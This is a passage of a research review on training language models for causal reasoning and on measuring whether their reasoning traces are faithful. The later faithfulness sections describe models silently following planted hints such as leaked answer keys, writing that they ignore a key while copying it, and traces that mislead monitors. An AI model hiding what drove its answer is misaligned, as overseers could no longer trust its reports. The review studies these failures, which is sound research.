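In *When Does Pre-Trained Capacity Help Causal Learning?*, Xu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on observed outcomes, then on counterfactual outcomes, and finally with a method like DPO. They evaluated only the finished system and acknowledge that they can't say which stage produced the results.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

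A fair test would train the same starting model with each method on the same questions. Both models would write out their reasoning, have the same set of parameters updated, and make the same number of attempts. Researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each method, since a rate that suits one may harm the other, and repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

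A comparison of SFT and RL would also have to separate the training method from the source of the solutions. SFT on a teacher's text teaches the model another model's way of reasoning, whereas RL builds on what the model already does. Lu and colleagues removed this difference by using the model's own correct solutions for SFT, but RL still had far more attempts.

UniCo would suit such an experiment because a program can check every answer. Researchers could use each method to train one model on a single type of question and another on the full mixture, then test all four models on while loops, word problems and Corr2Cause. If SFT matched RL only when trained on the full mixture, narrow data would explain its poor results in earlier studies. If RL did better with both datasets, given equal numbers of attempts, its advantage would have to come from something SFT lacks, such as learning from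 wrong answers or from new attempts as the model improves.

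## How trained models still fail

Both SFT and RL can leave a model dependent on features of its training questions that are unrelated to causation, such as variable names. A model may also ignore a question's premises because they contradict what it learned in training. A language model that calculates well when a question states the whole causal model may still be unable to infer one from data.

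### Reliance on wording

The best-known example comes from Corr2Cause, the test of which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, researchers fine-tuned 17 models on its roughly 200,000 training items, then changed the test items in two ways that left the right answers the same. One version reworded the causal claim. The other renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so A became Z and B became Y. The table shows F1 scores for five of the models. Random guessing would score about 20.

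| Fine-tuned model | Original items | Claim reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (pre-trained on inference) | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| BERT-Base (pre-trained on inference) | 89.9 | 65.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

After the renaming, the RoBERTa model still accepted few invalid claims, but it accepted only 30% of the valid claims of the form "A causes something else which causes B", down from 94%. It probably defaulted to answering "invalid", which is correct for about four fifths of all items.

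The scores on the original items may also be too high. The first release of the data contained duplicates, because "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" produce the same sentence. Some test items may therefore have had exact copies in the training set.

These 2023 results concern models that are now very old, so they don't show that a current model would fail in the same way. Later work mostly tried to make models follow a procedure instead of training them on more items. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), having Qwen3-32B build a causal graph before answering raised its F1 from 32.7 to 48.3. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) studies reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Sgouritsa and colleagues split the problem into steps, and the gains persisted after both renaming and rewording. Training can still help, since SFT on UniCo improved Qwen3-4B's score without using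 any Corr2Cause items.

Variable names can affect a model's answers even if it has had no causal training. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names in CLadder's questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. On intervention questions, where guessing would give 50%, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine models with at least 70 billion parameters.

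When placeholders replaced the real terms, the small models lost the most on topics with familiar answers, dropping 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking. On questions that already used nonsense words, placeholders made no difference on average. This suggests that the models had partly been answering from general knowledge about vaccines and smoking.

However, the models had to answer in a single word, which left no room for calculation. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about equally well with ordinary and nonsense words.

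The replacement also damages some questions. One item gives the rates at which an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't. The question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou's program replaced "drinking" with X₂ but left "drink" unchanged, so the new question is whether "X₂ coffee" makes the alarm more likely to ring, and the item doesn't define X₂.

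The losses were much larger on two tests of everyday reasoning. The nine large models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, a set of what-if questions, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE, which asks about common causes and effects. The program replaced every noun in these questions, which can remove the facts needed to answer them. CLadder is the fairer test because its questions supply the relevant probabilities.

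### Training on changed names

Yu tried to remove this dependence with Vernier, which trains a model on the named and placeholder versions of 1,500 CLadder questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 8 points lower on the placeholder versions. Training on the named versions alone widened the gap to 9.5 points. Training on both versions reduced it to 1 point, and with an added penalty for disagreement between the two answers, the model scored slightly higher on the placeholder versions than on the named ones. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after training with the penalty, averaged over three runs. The training did not include CRASS or e-CARE.

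| Test | Named: before → after | Placeholders: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 62.5% → 86.8% | 54.5% → 89.3% |
| CRASS | 84.5% → 87.0% | 50.5% → 62.2% |
| e-CARE | 81.5% → 81.0% | 58.5% → 62.2% |

The training worked very well on CLadder, but the model may have learned the test's patterns instead of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues showed that comparing two of the probabilities answers many of CLadder's questions, and this shortcut works just as well with placeholders. The smaller gains on CRASS and e-CARE fit this explanation, although some of their placeholder questions may be unanswerable. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, improved on CRASS, but its gap on e-CARE grew from 19.5 to 22 points. Qwen2.5-14B also became less reliable on CLadder when the placeholders looked different from those in training (VAR_A instead of X₁, for example).

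Yu also looked for the source of the disagreement inside untrained models. Just before Qwen2.5-7B answered a placeholder question, Yu replaced the internal state about 80% of the way through its layers with the one from the named version. The model then gave its answer to the named version 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the state came from an unrelated question. Yu concludes that the model still has the information it needs in the placeholder version but reads it out differently. The experiment shows that this internal state controls the answer, but it can't show that the placeholder version contained the information, because the transplanted state came from the named version.

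Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to the same problem. Chen and colleagues normally trained with three kinds of variable names: real names with plausible causal relations, real names with random relations, and random four-letter strings. When they used GRPO on only the questions with meaningful names, accuracy fell on most of their tests:

| Test | All kinds of names | Meaningful names only |
|---|---|---|
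| CaLM | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| Redundant facts added | 92.0% | 87.9% |
| Confounding | 86.5% | 76.3% |
| Name of the quantity removed | about 91% | 52.7% |
| Necessary facts removed | 86.5% | 88.7% |

We can learn little from the last result, because every question in that test has the same right answer. The loss of about 38 points when the question no longer names the quantity is much more serious, and it barely shows up in scores on the main test, CaLM. Training with nonsense names seems to have taught the model to work out what is being asked from a question's structure. These names are also very easy to add when a program writes the questions.

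### Prior knowledge and unfamiliar premises

Some questions require a model to set aside part of the general knowledge it would usually be right to use. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. The model has to drop the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. "Counterfactual" here means a premise that contradicts known facts, so no abduction is necessary.

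The main experiment used yes-or-no questions about causes. Each began with an assumption that confirmed the model's knowledge, added to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to the question. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 with thinking, and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 examples with written reasoning. The accuracies are approximate.

| Assumption and question | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
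|---|---|---|
| Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | 90% |
| Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | near 50% | slightly higher |
| Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, with GPT-5 near 100% | higher than GPT-4o before |

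Fine-tuning helped most when the assumption was new but didn't conflict with anything the model had already learned. When it did conflict, the models did barely better than guessing, and fine-tuning changed little.

Ambiguous questions may explain some of these failures. The expected answer about cactuses is "yes", because more desert means more room for them. But the model is only told to assume that rain causes deserts to expand, not that rain has lost its other effects, so it could reasonably answer that so much rain would harm the cactuses. The fine-tuning also used only 38,754 tokens in total, which makes it a weak test of what training could achieve.

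Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, to study the problem without the effects of a commercial model's other training. The models learned to combine two facts, such as a tower's city and that city's country. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed fact. The change affected the first step in a third of these questions and the second step in another third, and it was irrelevant in the rest.

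The models first learned to repeat the last thing mentioned in the premise. This works for "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", but it fails for "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", where the premise is irrelevant. With more training, they stopped relying on this shortcut alone but never did well on irrelevant premises. The same models easily learned to write out the two steps for ordinary questions, so fine-tuning had not simply erased their knowledge.

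Mixing the changed-fact questions into the original training worked far better, with accuracy approaching 100% on all three kinds. This remedy is hard to apply to an existing language model because it requires repeating the pre-training.

The small models relied too much on the premise, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 too little. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models have learned to stick to known facts because developers reward factual accuracy, but didn't test this.

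In other tasks, a model is right to ignore a statement in the prompt. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned to judge whether one event in a news text caused another. Their accuracy barely changed when every question came with a false statement about its answer. A model therefore has to tell whether a statement is an assumption it should reason from or a claim it should check. Training on only one of these tasks could make it worse at the other.

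### Learning a causal model from data

Most of the training questions described so far state the causal model, so the solver may have to infer a hidden value but not which variable causes which. Learning causal structure from data is a different problem, and observations alone can't solve it in general.

Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, and both are in the same state 80% of the time. Lamp A might control lamp B through a faulty circuit, B might control A, or a hidden timer might control both. If someone switches A on, B will be on with probability 0.8 if A controls it, and 0.5 otherwise. Watching the lamps for another year would give more precise estimates of how often each is on and how often they match, but all three explanations would still fit. Switching A on and off a few dozen times would very probably show whether it controls B.

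Assumptions can rule out some explanations. Corr2Cause assumes no hidden variables, which would exclude the timer. But its 5,984 graphs with six variables fall into only 2,207 groups that can be told apart from observations, an average of about 2.7 graphs per group.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, try to get around the limit by asking about interventions. A language model proposes several causal graphs and then answers questions such as whether C would change if someone set A. A separate program compares each answer with what each graph predicts. If the program assumes that answers are right 80% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds of a graph that predicted it by four, relative to a graph that didn't. After enough questions, one graph should be much more probable than the others.

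The method is weak because nobody carries out the interventions. The language model has only the original correlations, so its answers can't supply the missing evidence. Roy and Parbhoo prove that the method finds the right graph, but the proof assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time. They also give the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C as an example of graphs that the premises should distinguish, but both fit exactly the same correlations, as the earlier Corr2Cause example showed. Their larger test, with up to 24 variables, can't show that the method works either, because every right answer is negative and a program that always rejected the claim would score 100%.

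### When observations drown out experiments

Real interventional data should help, and Xun (2026) tested this in *Evidence-Type Competition* by training small transformers from scratch on records from invented worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden common cause makes X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, like the case of the drug that looked harmful because doctors gave it to sicker patients. Each question contains a few records from one world and asks what Y would be if someone set X to a given value.

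In the first experiment, the questions contained only observations, and Xun varied the share of interventional examples in training.

| Interventional share | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction of effect | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

More interventional training made the predicted effects larger, but it didn't make their direction more accurate. This is partly because, when there is a hidden common cause, observations of a new world don't reveal the direction of the effect, however many experiments the model has seen in other worlds. The percentages also appear to come from only ten worlds, so the differences between them mean little.

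The next comparison is more informative because some questions included the results of experiments on X. Xun trained a separate model for each kind of question, always with 100% interventional training, and tested them on 50 worlds.

| Records in the question | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Four observations and two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
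| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Since the records are noisy, even a model that interpreted the experiments perfectly would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds, so the four errors in the last row are no more than expected. In the mixed questions, the experiments contained evidence of the right direction, but the model often followed the observations. Doubling the number of experiments didn't help. When Xun removed the observations, the same model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. It had learned to use experimental results but often failed to use them when the observations suggested the opposite direction.

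Adding observations gradually had a similar effect. When each question included four experiments, the model got 31 of 37 worlds right with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. At 0.93 billion parameters, the model for mixed questions still chose the wrong direction in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the model that saw only experiments. The larger models also predicted almost no effect in many worlds, so they were not better overall.

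Every effect in the training data was positive, and the models learned to predict positive effects. Xun converted 27 CLadder problems with negative effects into the same format, and the two models given experiments got the direction of the effect wrong in 25 and 24 of them.

Xun retrained both models with positive and negative effects in random order, which uses the same principle as an answer-flipping pair. On worlds like those in training, the experiments-only model's predicted effects rose from 18% to 74% of their true size, while the mixed model's predictions fell to roughly zero. On the CLadder worlds, both models were still biased towards positive effects, so balancing the training data corrected this bias only on worlds like the training ones.

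These models read symbols and numbers, and are far smaller than the language models people use. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) uses text that is closer to ordinary language. Its researchers generated worlds with known graphs and true-or-false rules, described examples from them in text, and fine-tuned language models on the descriptions. The models therefore had to learn each world during training instead of reading its rules in the question.

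The models learned individual causal rules, and could handle a changed mix of cases if the training had included some examples of it. But they struggled to combine familiar rules into new causal chains, handle new structures, and apply what they had learned in one task to another. The researchers conclude that the models store local causal facts without building an accurate model of the whole world. Hüyük and colleagues found less severe failures with their candy puzzle, where training on two links of a chain helped models reason about the effect along the whole chain. But their questions stated all the rules, which makes combining them much easier.

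### From invented worlds to real studies

In practice, people rarely know the causal graph and often disagree about it. Chen and colleagues' questions avoid this difficulty by describing a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". Someone analysing hospital records can't assume that. Nobody may have recorded how ill the patients were, or the doctors may disagree about whether a symptom came before the drug or was a side effect. In the first drug example, whether the drug looked helpful or harmful would depend on which doctors were right, and better arithmetic wouldn't settle that.

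UniCo tests whether data could determine an effect at all, which is closer to what an analyst needs to know, but its questions still supply the causal graph. The medical programs of Astorga and colleagues cover realistic subjects, but they also treat the causal model as correct by definition.

Results on real text are mixed. Chen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model improved greatly on CaLM but stayed at about 80% on CausalProbe-E, whose questions come from news articles. It had room to improve there, so those questions seem to require a different skill from the one it gained on invented worlds. Chen and colleagues say they don't intend their models as general-purpose tools for causal inference.

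Training on real text can improve a model's performance on other real text. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, fine-tuning on one collection of event pairs raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's mean accuracy on another collection from 51.5% to 66.8%. But the task only requires the model to recognise which events a text presents as cause and effect, not to judge whether the writer was right.

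A test on real causal studies would have to include that judgement. Researchers could give a trained model the records from an observational study and ask it to choose which variables to adjust for, say what might be missing, and estimate the effect. They could then compare its estimate with the result of a randomised trial on the same question. The trial would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model could recall the result.

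## What it means for a reasoning trace to be faithful

Several of the studies above, including those by Lu and colleagues and by Vashishtha and colleagues, analysed models' written solutions to find out what the models had learned from training. These analyses assume that a model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote down. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The definition concerns only how the model reached its answer, so a trace can be good in several other ways and still be unfaithful.

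Faithfulness is different from correctness. In the earlier program example, a run with x = 20 gave 23, and the question was what x = 10 would have given. Suppose a model remembers from training that the answer is 13, then writes that r must be 3 and that 10 + 3 = 13. The reasoning is correct, but the model didn't use it to reach the answer, so the trace is unfaithful. If another model misreads the rule, writes 10 × 3 = 30 and answers 30, its trace is wrong but may be entirely faithful.

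A plausible trace convinces a reader. In the drug example, a model could learn from badly designed pairs to answer "no" whenever it sees the word "doctors". If it then explains that doctors may have given the drug to sicker patients, a statistician would accept the explanation, although it played no part in producing the answer.

A reasoning trace is internally consistent if its steps agree with one another and with the answer. But a trace can be consistent even if the model chose the answer first, for example because a professor in the prompt recommended it, and then chose premises that lead to it.

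Faithfulness is also distinct from usefulness to an overseer. If a model finds a leaked answer key, writes that it will ignore the key, and copies from it anyway, the trace misdescribes where the answer came from, but a reader still learns that there was a key to copy. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises Baker and colleagues' argument that traces can remain informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful. A faithful trace can also be of little use, for example when it is 10,000 words long and the overseer has a minute to read it.

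### Through the trace or around it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats faithfulness as a causal question. A prompt P can affect the answer A through the trace C (P → C → A) or directly (P → A). The more of the effect is direct, the less we can learn about the answer from the trace.

A model can have two ways to reach an answer, through its reasoning trace or directly from the input. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with substituted causal graphs, the model usually followed the graph when it had no access to the original correlations, but usually bypassed the graph when it did.

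Jia and colleagues list three requirements for a faithful trace:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace alone is enough to predict the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

The model that remembered 13 meets the first two requirements and fails the third, because it would answer 13 whatever it had written.

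Even all three together don't guarantee faithfulness. A model biased toward agreeing with a professor could write one-sided arguments for the professor's answer and then base its own answer on them. The trace would determine the answer, and changing the trace would change the answer, but the trace would leave out why the arguments were one-sided. The essay *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* cites a similar objection, that the scheme question → trace → answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't necessary because a model could get its answer from an internal calculation and also write down the steps of that calculation accurately.

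### Planted hints

The best-known test of faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Young reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints such as an expert's suggested answer and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

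Young repeated the test on 12 open models, most of them newer, with 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A case counted only if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters predicted almost none of the variation between models.

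The table covers the five text-based hints. The last column shows scores for the same traces from a different method, which searches for keywords and passes only the unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
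| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the measured rate of acknowledgement ranges from about half to nearly always, depending on the judge. A trace that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons passes the keyword search, but Claude may decide that it doesn't show the professor's influence. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% here but 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap.

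The low figure for the earlier-conversation hint may be partly due to chance. Only 650 of 5,976 runs switched to the hinted answer, and any change to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer. When Young moved the target answer to the top of the list, models switched to it in 186 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches were also due to chance, the models had no influence from the hint to report in those runs, and the rate among the other 464 would be about 50%.

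Models also tend to acknowledge hints in the trace but not in the final answer. By a rough keyword count, hints came up in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses the warning.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant that places the hint inside the trace. The researchers insert a fragment telling the model to leave out an expected item, for example to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. They check whether the model reports this reason. As the title indicates, the fragments affected the answers, but the models did not report this influence.

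### When a missing hint proves little

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. On the usual test, the three small models they studied failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced each trace that left out the hint with three dots. In some settings this changed up to 60% of the answers, so those traces had influenced the answers.

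To find out how much, they separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, trace written after the hint) − p(original question, original trace)

Suppose p is 0.10 for the original question and trace, 0.25 when only the hint is added, and 0.60 when only the trace is swapped. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50. In the experiment, traces that never mentioned the professor had a clear indirect effect for every combination of model and test. When tags in the prompt revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, as we would expect if the model copies the answer and then writes a justification.

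Zaman and Srivastava call the traces with an indirect effect incomplete, not unfaithful. One example is a trace that gives one-sided arguments for the professor's answer. The arguments influenced the model, but a reader would still be misled about why the model made them.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one trace in a batch mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this figure was close to 90% with 16 traces. They take the steady rise with batch size as a sign that the model reasons about the hint every time and just lacks room to mention it. But the figure has to rise with batch size if the model sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 89% of 16-trace batches would include a mention, but a user normally sees only one trace.

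Their judge was also poor at this task. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The results of the three-dots test still held when they kept only traces with none of the hint's words.

### Cutting and editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that change the reasoning trace but keep the question the same. They ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

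| Change to the trace | Possibility that it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut it off partway and ask for the answer | The model had already settled on its answer |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written |
| Replace it with dots | The extra text helps only by giving the model more computation |
| Reword it | The wording contains a hidden code |

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The error affected the model's answer, so the model was using its trace.

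How often the trace changed the answer depended on the test. Compared with no trace, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so the trace could add little there, but on algebra it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against the last two possibilities in the table.

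If editing part of a trace changes the answer, the model was using that part, but an unchanged answer has several possible explanations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models. On school maths problems, this changed the answer for 87.5% of o4-mini's steps and 8.8% of GPT-5.4's. They call traces like GPT-5.4's decorative.

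A model may have used a step even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. In the paper's own medical example, a 61-year-old man has mottled skin on his feet, kidney damage and a raised count of one type of white blood cell two weeks after a heart procedure. Removing the blood count hardly ever changes Claude Opus's diagnosis in cases like this, but it might not change a doctor's either, since the other findings support the same diagnosis. A model can also redo a missing calculation from the question. Kimi-K2.5's trace as a whole was clearly essential, since the model got 2% of the maths problems right without written steps and 96% with them, yet removing any single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

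### RFEval

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, ICLR 2026) combines an edited trace with a check for consistency. Dai and colleagues used it to test models trained on UniCo.

The benchmark has 7,186 items on code, maths, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law and the review of scientific papers. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer, and GPT-5 removed the unconvincing arguments. Human reviewers checked 70 items and approved about 90% of them, but only 65% of those on code.

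A model first answers each question normally. It then answers again with the flawed argument at the start of its trace, as if it had written the argument itself. The researchers split each output into the trace, an optional explanation and the final answer, and o3 records which answer each part supports, called its stance. Human annotators mostly agreed with these labels. There are two conditions:

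- **Stance consistency:** each part has the same stance as the part before it, or points out the flaw that justifies a change.
- **Causal influence:** the new trace or the new answer has a different stance from its counterpart in the normal run.

In symbols, where r and a are the trace and answer in the normal run and r′ and a′ are the model's own continuation and answer after the planted argument, causal influence requires

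S(r′) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a)

The model is faithful on an item if both runs are consistent and there is causal influence. Han and colleagues count only items where the planted argument contradicts the model's normal trace, since otherwise they would have no reason to expect a change.

A faithful output can be wrong. For example, one question asks how many algebraic groups meet a condition. The correct answer is three, but the planted argument wrongly excludes one group. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters followed this argument and answered two. Its output counts as faithful because all of it supports the same answer.

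Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the lowest, at 26.1%. By subject, the share ranged from 24.2% for code to 70.2% for law. Larger models were more faithful in the Qwen3 family but less faithful in the gpt-oss family. Han and colleagues found no significant link between faithfulness and accuracy after accounting for differences between models and tasks.

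For most models, the most common failure was inconsistency after the planted argument. For example, a model might continue towards the wrong answer and then give the right one without explanation. The models' normal outputs were much more consistent, 99% of the time for Qwen3-32B, so ordinary consistency is a poor predictor of how a model will respond to this test.

A model can also score high because it accepts planted arguments too readily. Qwen3-32B scored 88.6% on logic questions, where it wrote an average of 47 tokens after a planted argument, compared with 1,608 normally. That leaves little room for objections, so it probably accepted most of the arguments and gave the answers they led to.

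### A model that catches the error

The definition has a problem when a model detects the planted mistake. The table applies the definition to four invented cases in which the right answer is A and the planted argument supports C.

| What the model does | Normal answer | New trace | New answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | A | C | C | Faithful |
| Points out the flaw and keeps its answer | A | A | A | Unfaithful |
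| Points out the flaw after getting the question wrong at first | B | A | A | Faithful |
| Ignores the argument without comment | A | A | A | Unfaithful |

The second model does everything a careful reasoner should, but it fails on causal influence because its stances are all the same as in the normal run. The fourth model, which gave no reason for departing from the argument, also fails. The third model passes only because it was wrong to begin with.

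Han and colleagues don't address this case directly. They describe causal influence as a check that the planted argument had any effect. In their published example of "faithful self-correction", Magistral-Small rejects a flawed argument about when a confession is inadmissible and gives the right answer. By their formula, this output can count as faithful only if the model got the question wrong in its normal run. They also warn that an output that looks unfaithful doesn't prove that the underlying process was unfaithful. A better verdict for the second model would be "undecided", because its answer didn't change and the test can't establish whether the new trace produced it.

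This could affect many of the results. If an output passes both consistency checks and fails only on causal influence, the model must have pointed out the flaw and returned to its original stance, because leaving the planted stance without comment would be inconsistent. Han and colleagues attribute 75% of Magistral-Small's failures and 69% of MiMo-7B-RL's to missing causal influence. They explain these as changes in the trace that did not affect the answer, but their formula counts a change in the trace as causal influence. In some of these failures, the model may have returned to its original answer without comment, which breaks both conditions, but the rest would be successful corrections.

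### What adding reinforcement learning did

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model after different kinds of training. The table shows the share of faithful outputs.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| RL only | 58.7% | – |
| SFT, then RL | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding RL after SFT lowered the score by about 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that SFT trains a model to reproduce a whole coherent solution, while the usual RL reward depends only on the format and the final answer. This is plausible, since such a reward doesn't penalize a trace that is inconsistent with the answer. However, RL without SFT left MiMo-7B's score almost unchanged.

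The problem with self-correction makes these results hard to interpret. From the published breakdown of failures, we can calculate that the version of MiMo trained with both SFT and RL failed on causal influence in about 37% of its outputs and on consistency after the planted argument in about 15%. For the RL-only version, the figures are 16% and 22%. The SFT and RL version scored lower overall even though it was less often inconsistent, and it lost points mainly by returning to its original stance. RL may have made it better at catching planted errors, which a reward for right answers would encourage. Han and colleagues give no such breakdown for the SFT-only version, so we can't tell how much of the 14-point drop self-correction explains.

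Basu and Chakraborty reach the opposite conclusion, that RL makes the written steps matter more. They found that removing a step usually changed the answers of o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models on maths problems. But the two DeepSeek models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, and the R1 models of those sizes were trained by SFT on the full R1's solutions. Basu and Chakraborty also classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained with RL partly because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the comparison circular.

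### Evidence from inside the network

All these tests change the text and observe what the model writes next. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations at each point in the trace. They also interrupted the model and forced it to answer immediately, and they had a monitor try to identify the answer using only the text written so far.

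On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor couldn't identify the answer until later. The trace continued as if the answer were still undecided, which the study calls performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three were less accurate at first and improved gradually, so more of the reasoning seems to have happened while the model was writing the trace. Lanham and colleagues found a similar difference between easy and hard questions just by cutting traces short.

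The probes add information that the trace doesn't contain, but they don't show that the model used it. An early answer in the activations could be a first guess that the model checks in writing and would drop if the check failed. To show that an internal state matters, researchers have to change it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with two small Pythia models on maths problems. They copied a few internal features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the right answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one.

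Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of the hint inside Llama-3.2-3B when its written solutions never mentioned the Stanford professor. They converted the model's activations into the words those activations most resembled. Words related to the hint still appeared among the top candidates, especially near "answer", after words like "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The hint was active inside the network at the points where the argument changed direction.

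Internal measurements of faithfulness can also conflict. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four other language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also ranked as more faithful, as expected, on a measure of how sensitive the answer was to each word. Blocking the answer's access to the trace should have affected Qwen3-8B more, but it affected the DeepSeek model more.

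No behavioural test can show on its own whether a trace is faithful, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. The model that remembered 13 might still answer 13 if we cut its trace short, but so might a model that quickly calculated 13 without writing out the steps. If we change r = 3 to r = 4 in the trace and the model answers 14, it can follow an altered trace, but it may still have ignored the original one. A planted hint tests only whether the model reports that hint, and nobody can plant every influence that might matter. Training a model to mention hints would improve its score on this test without making the rest of its trace more accurate.

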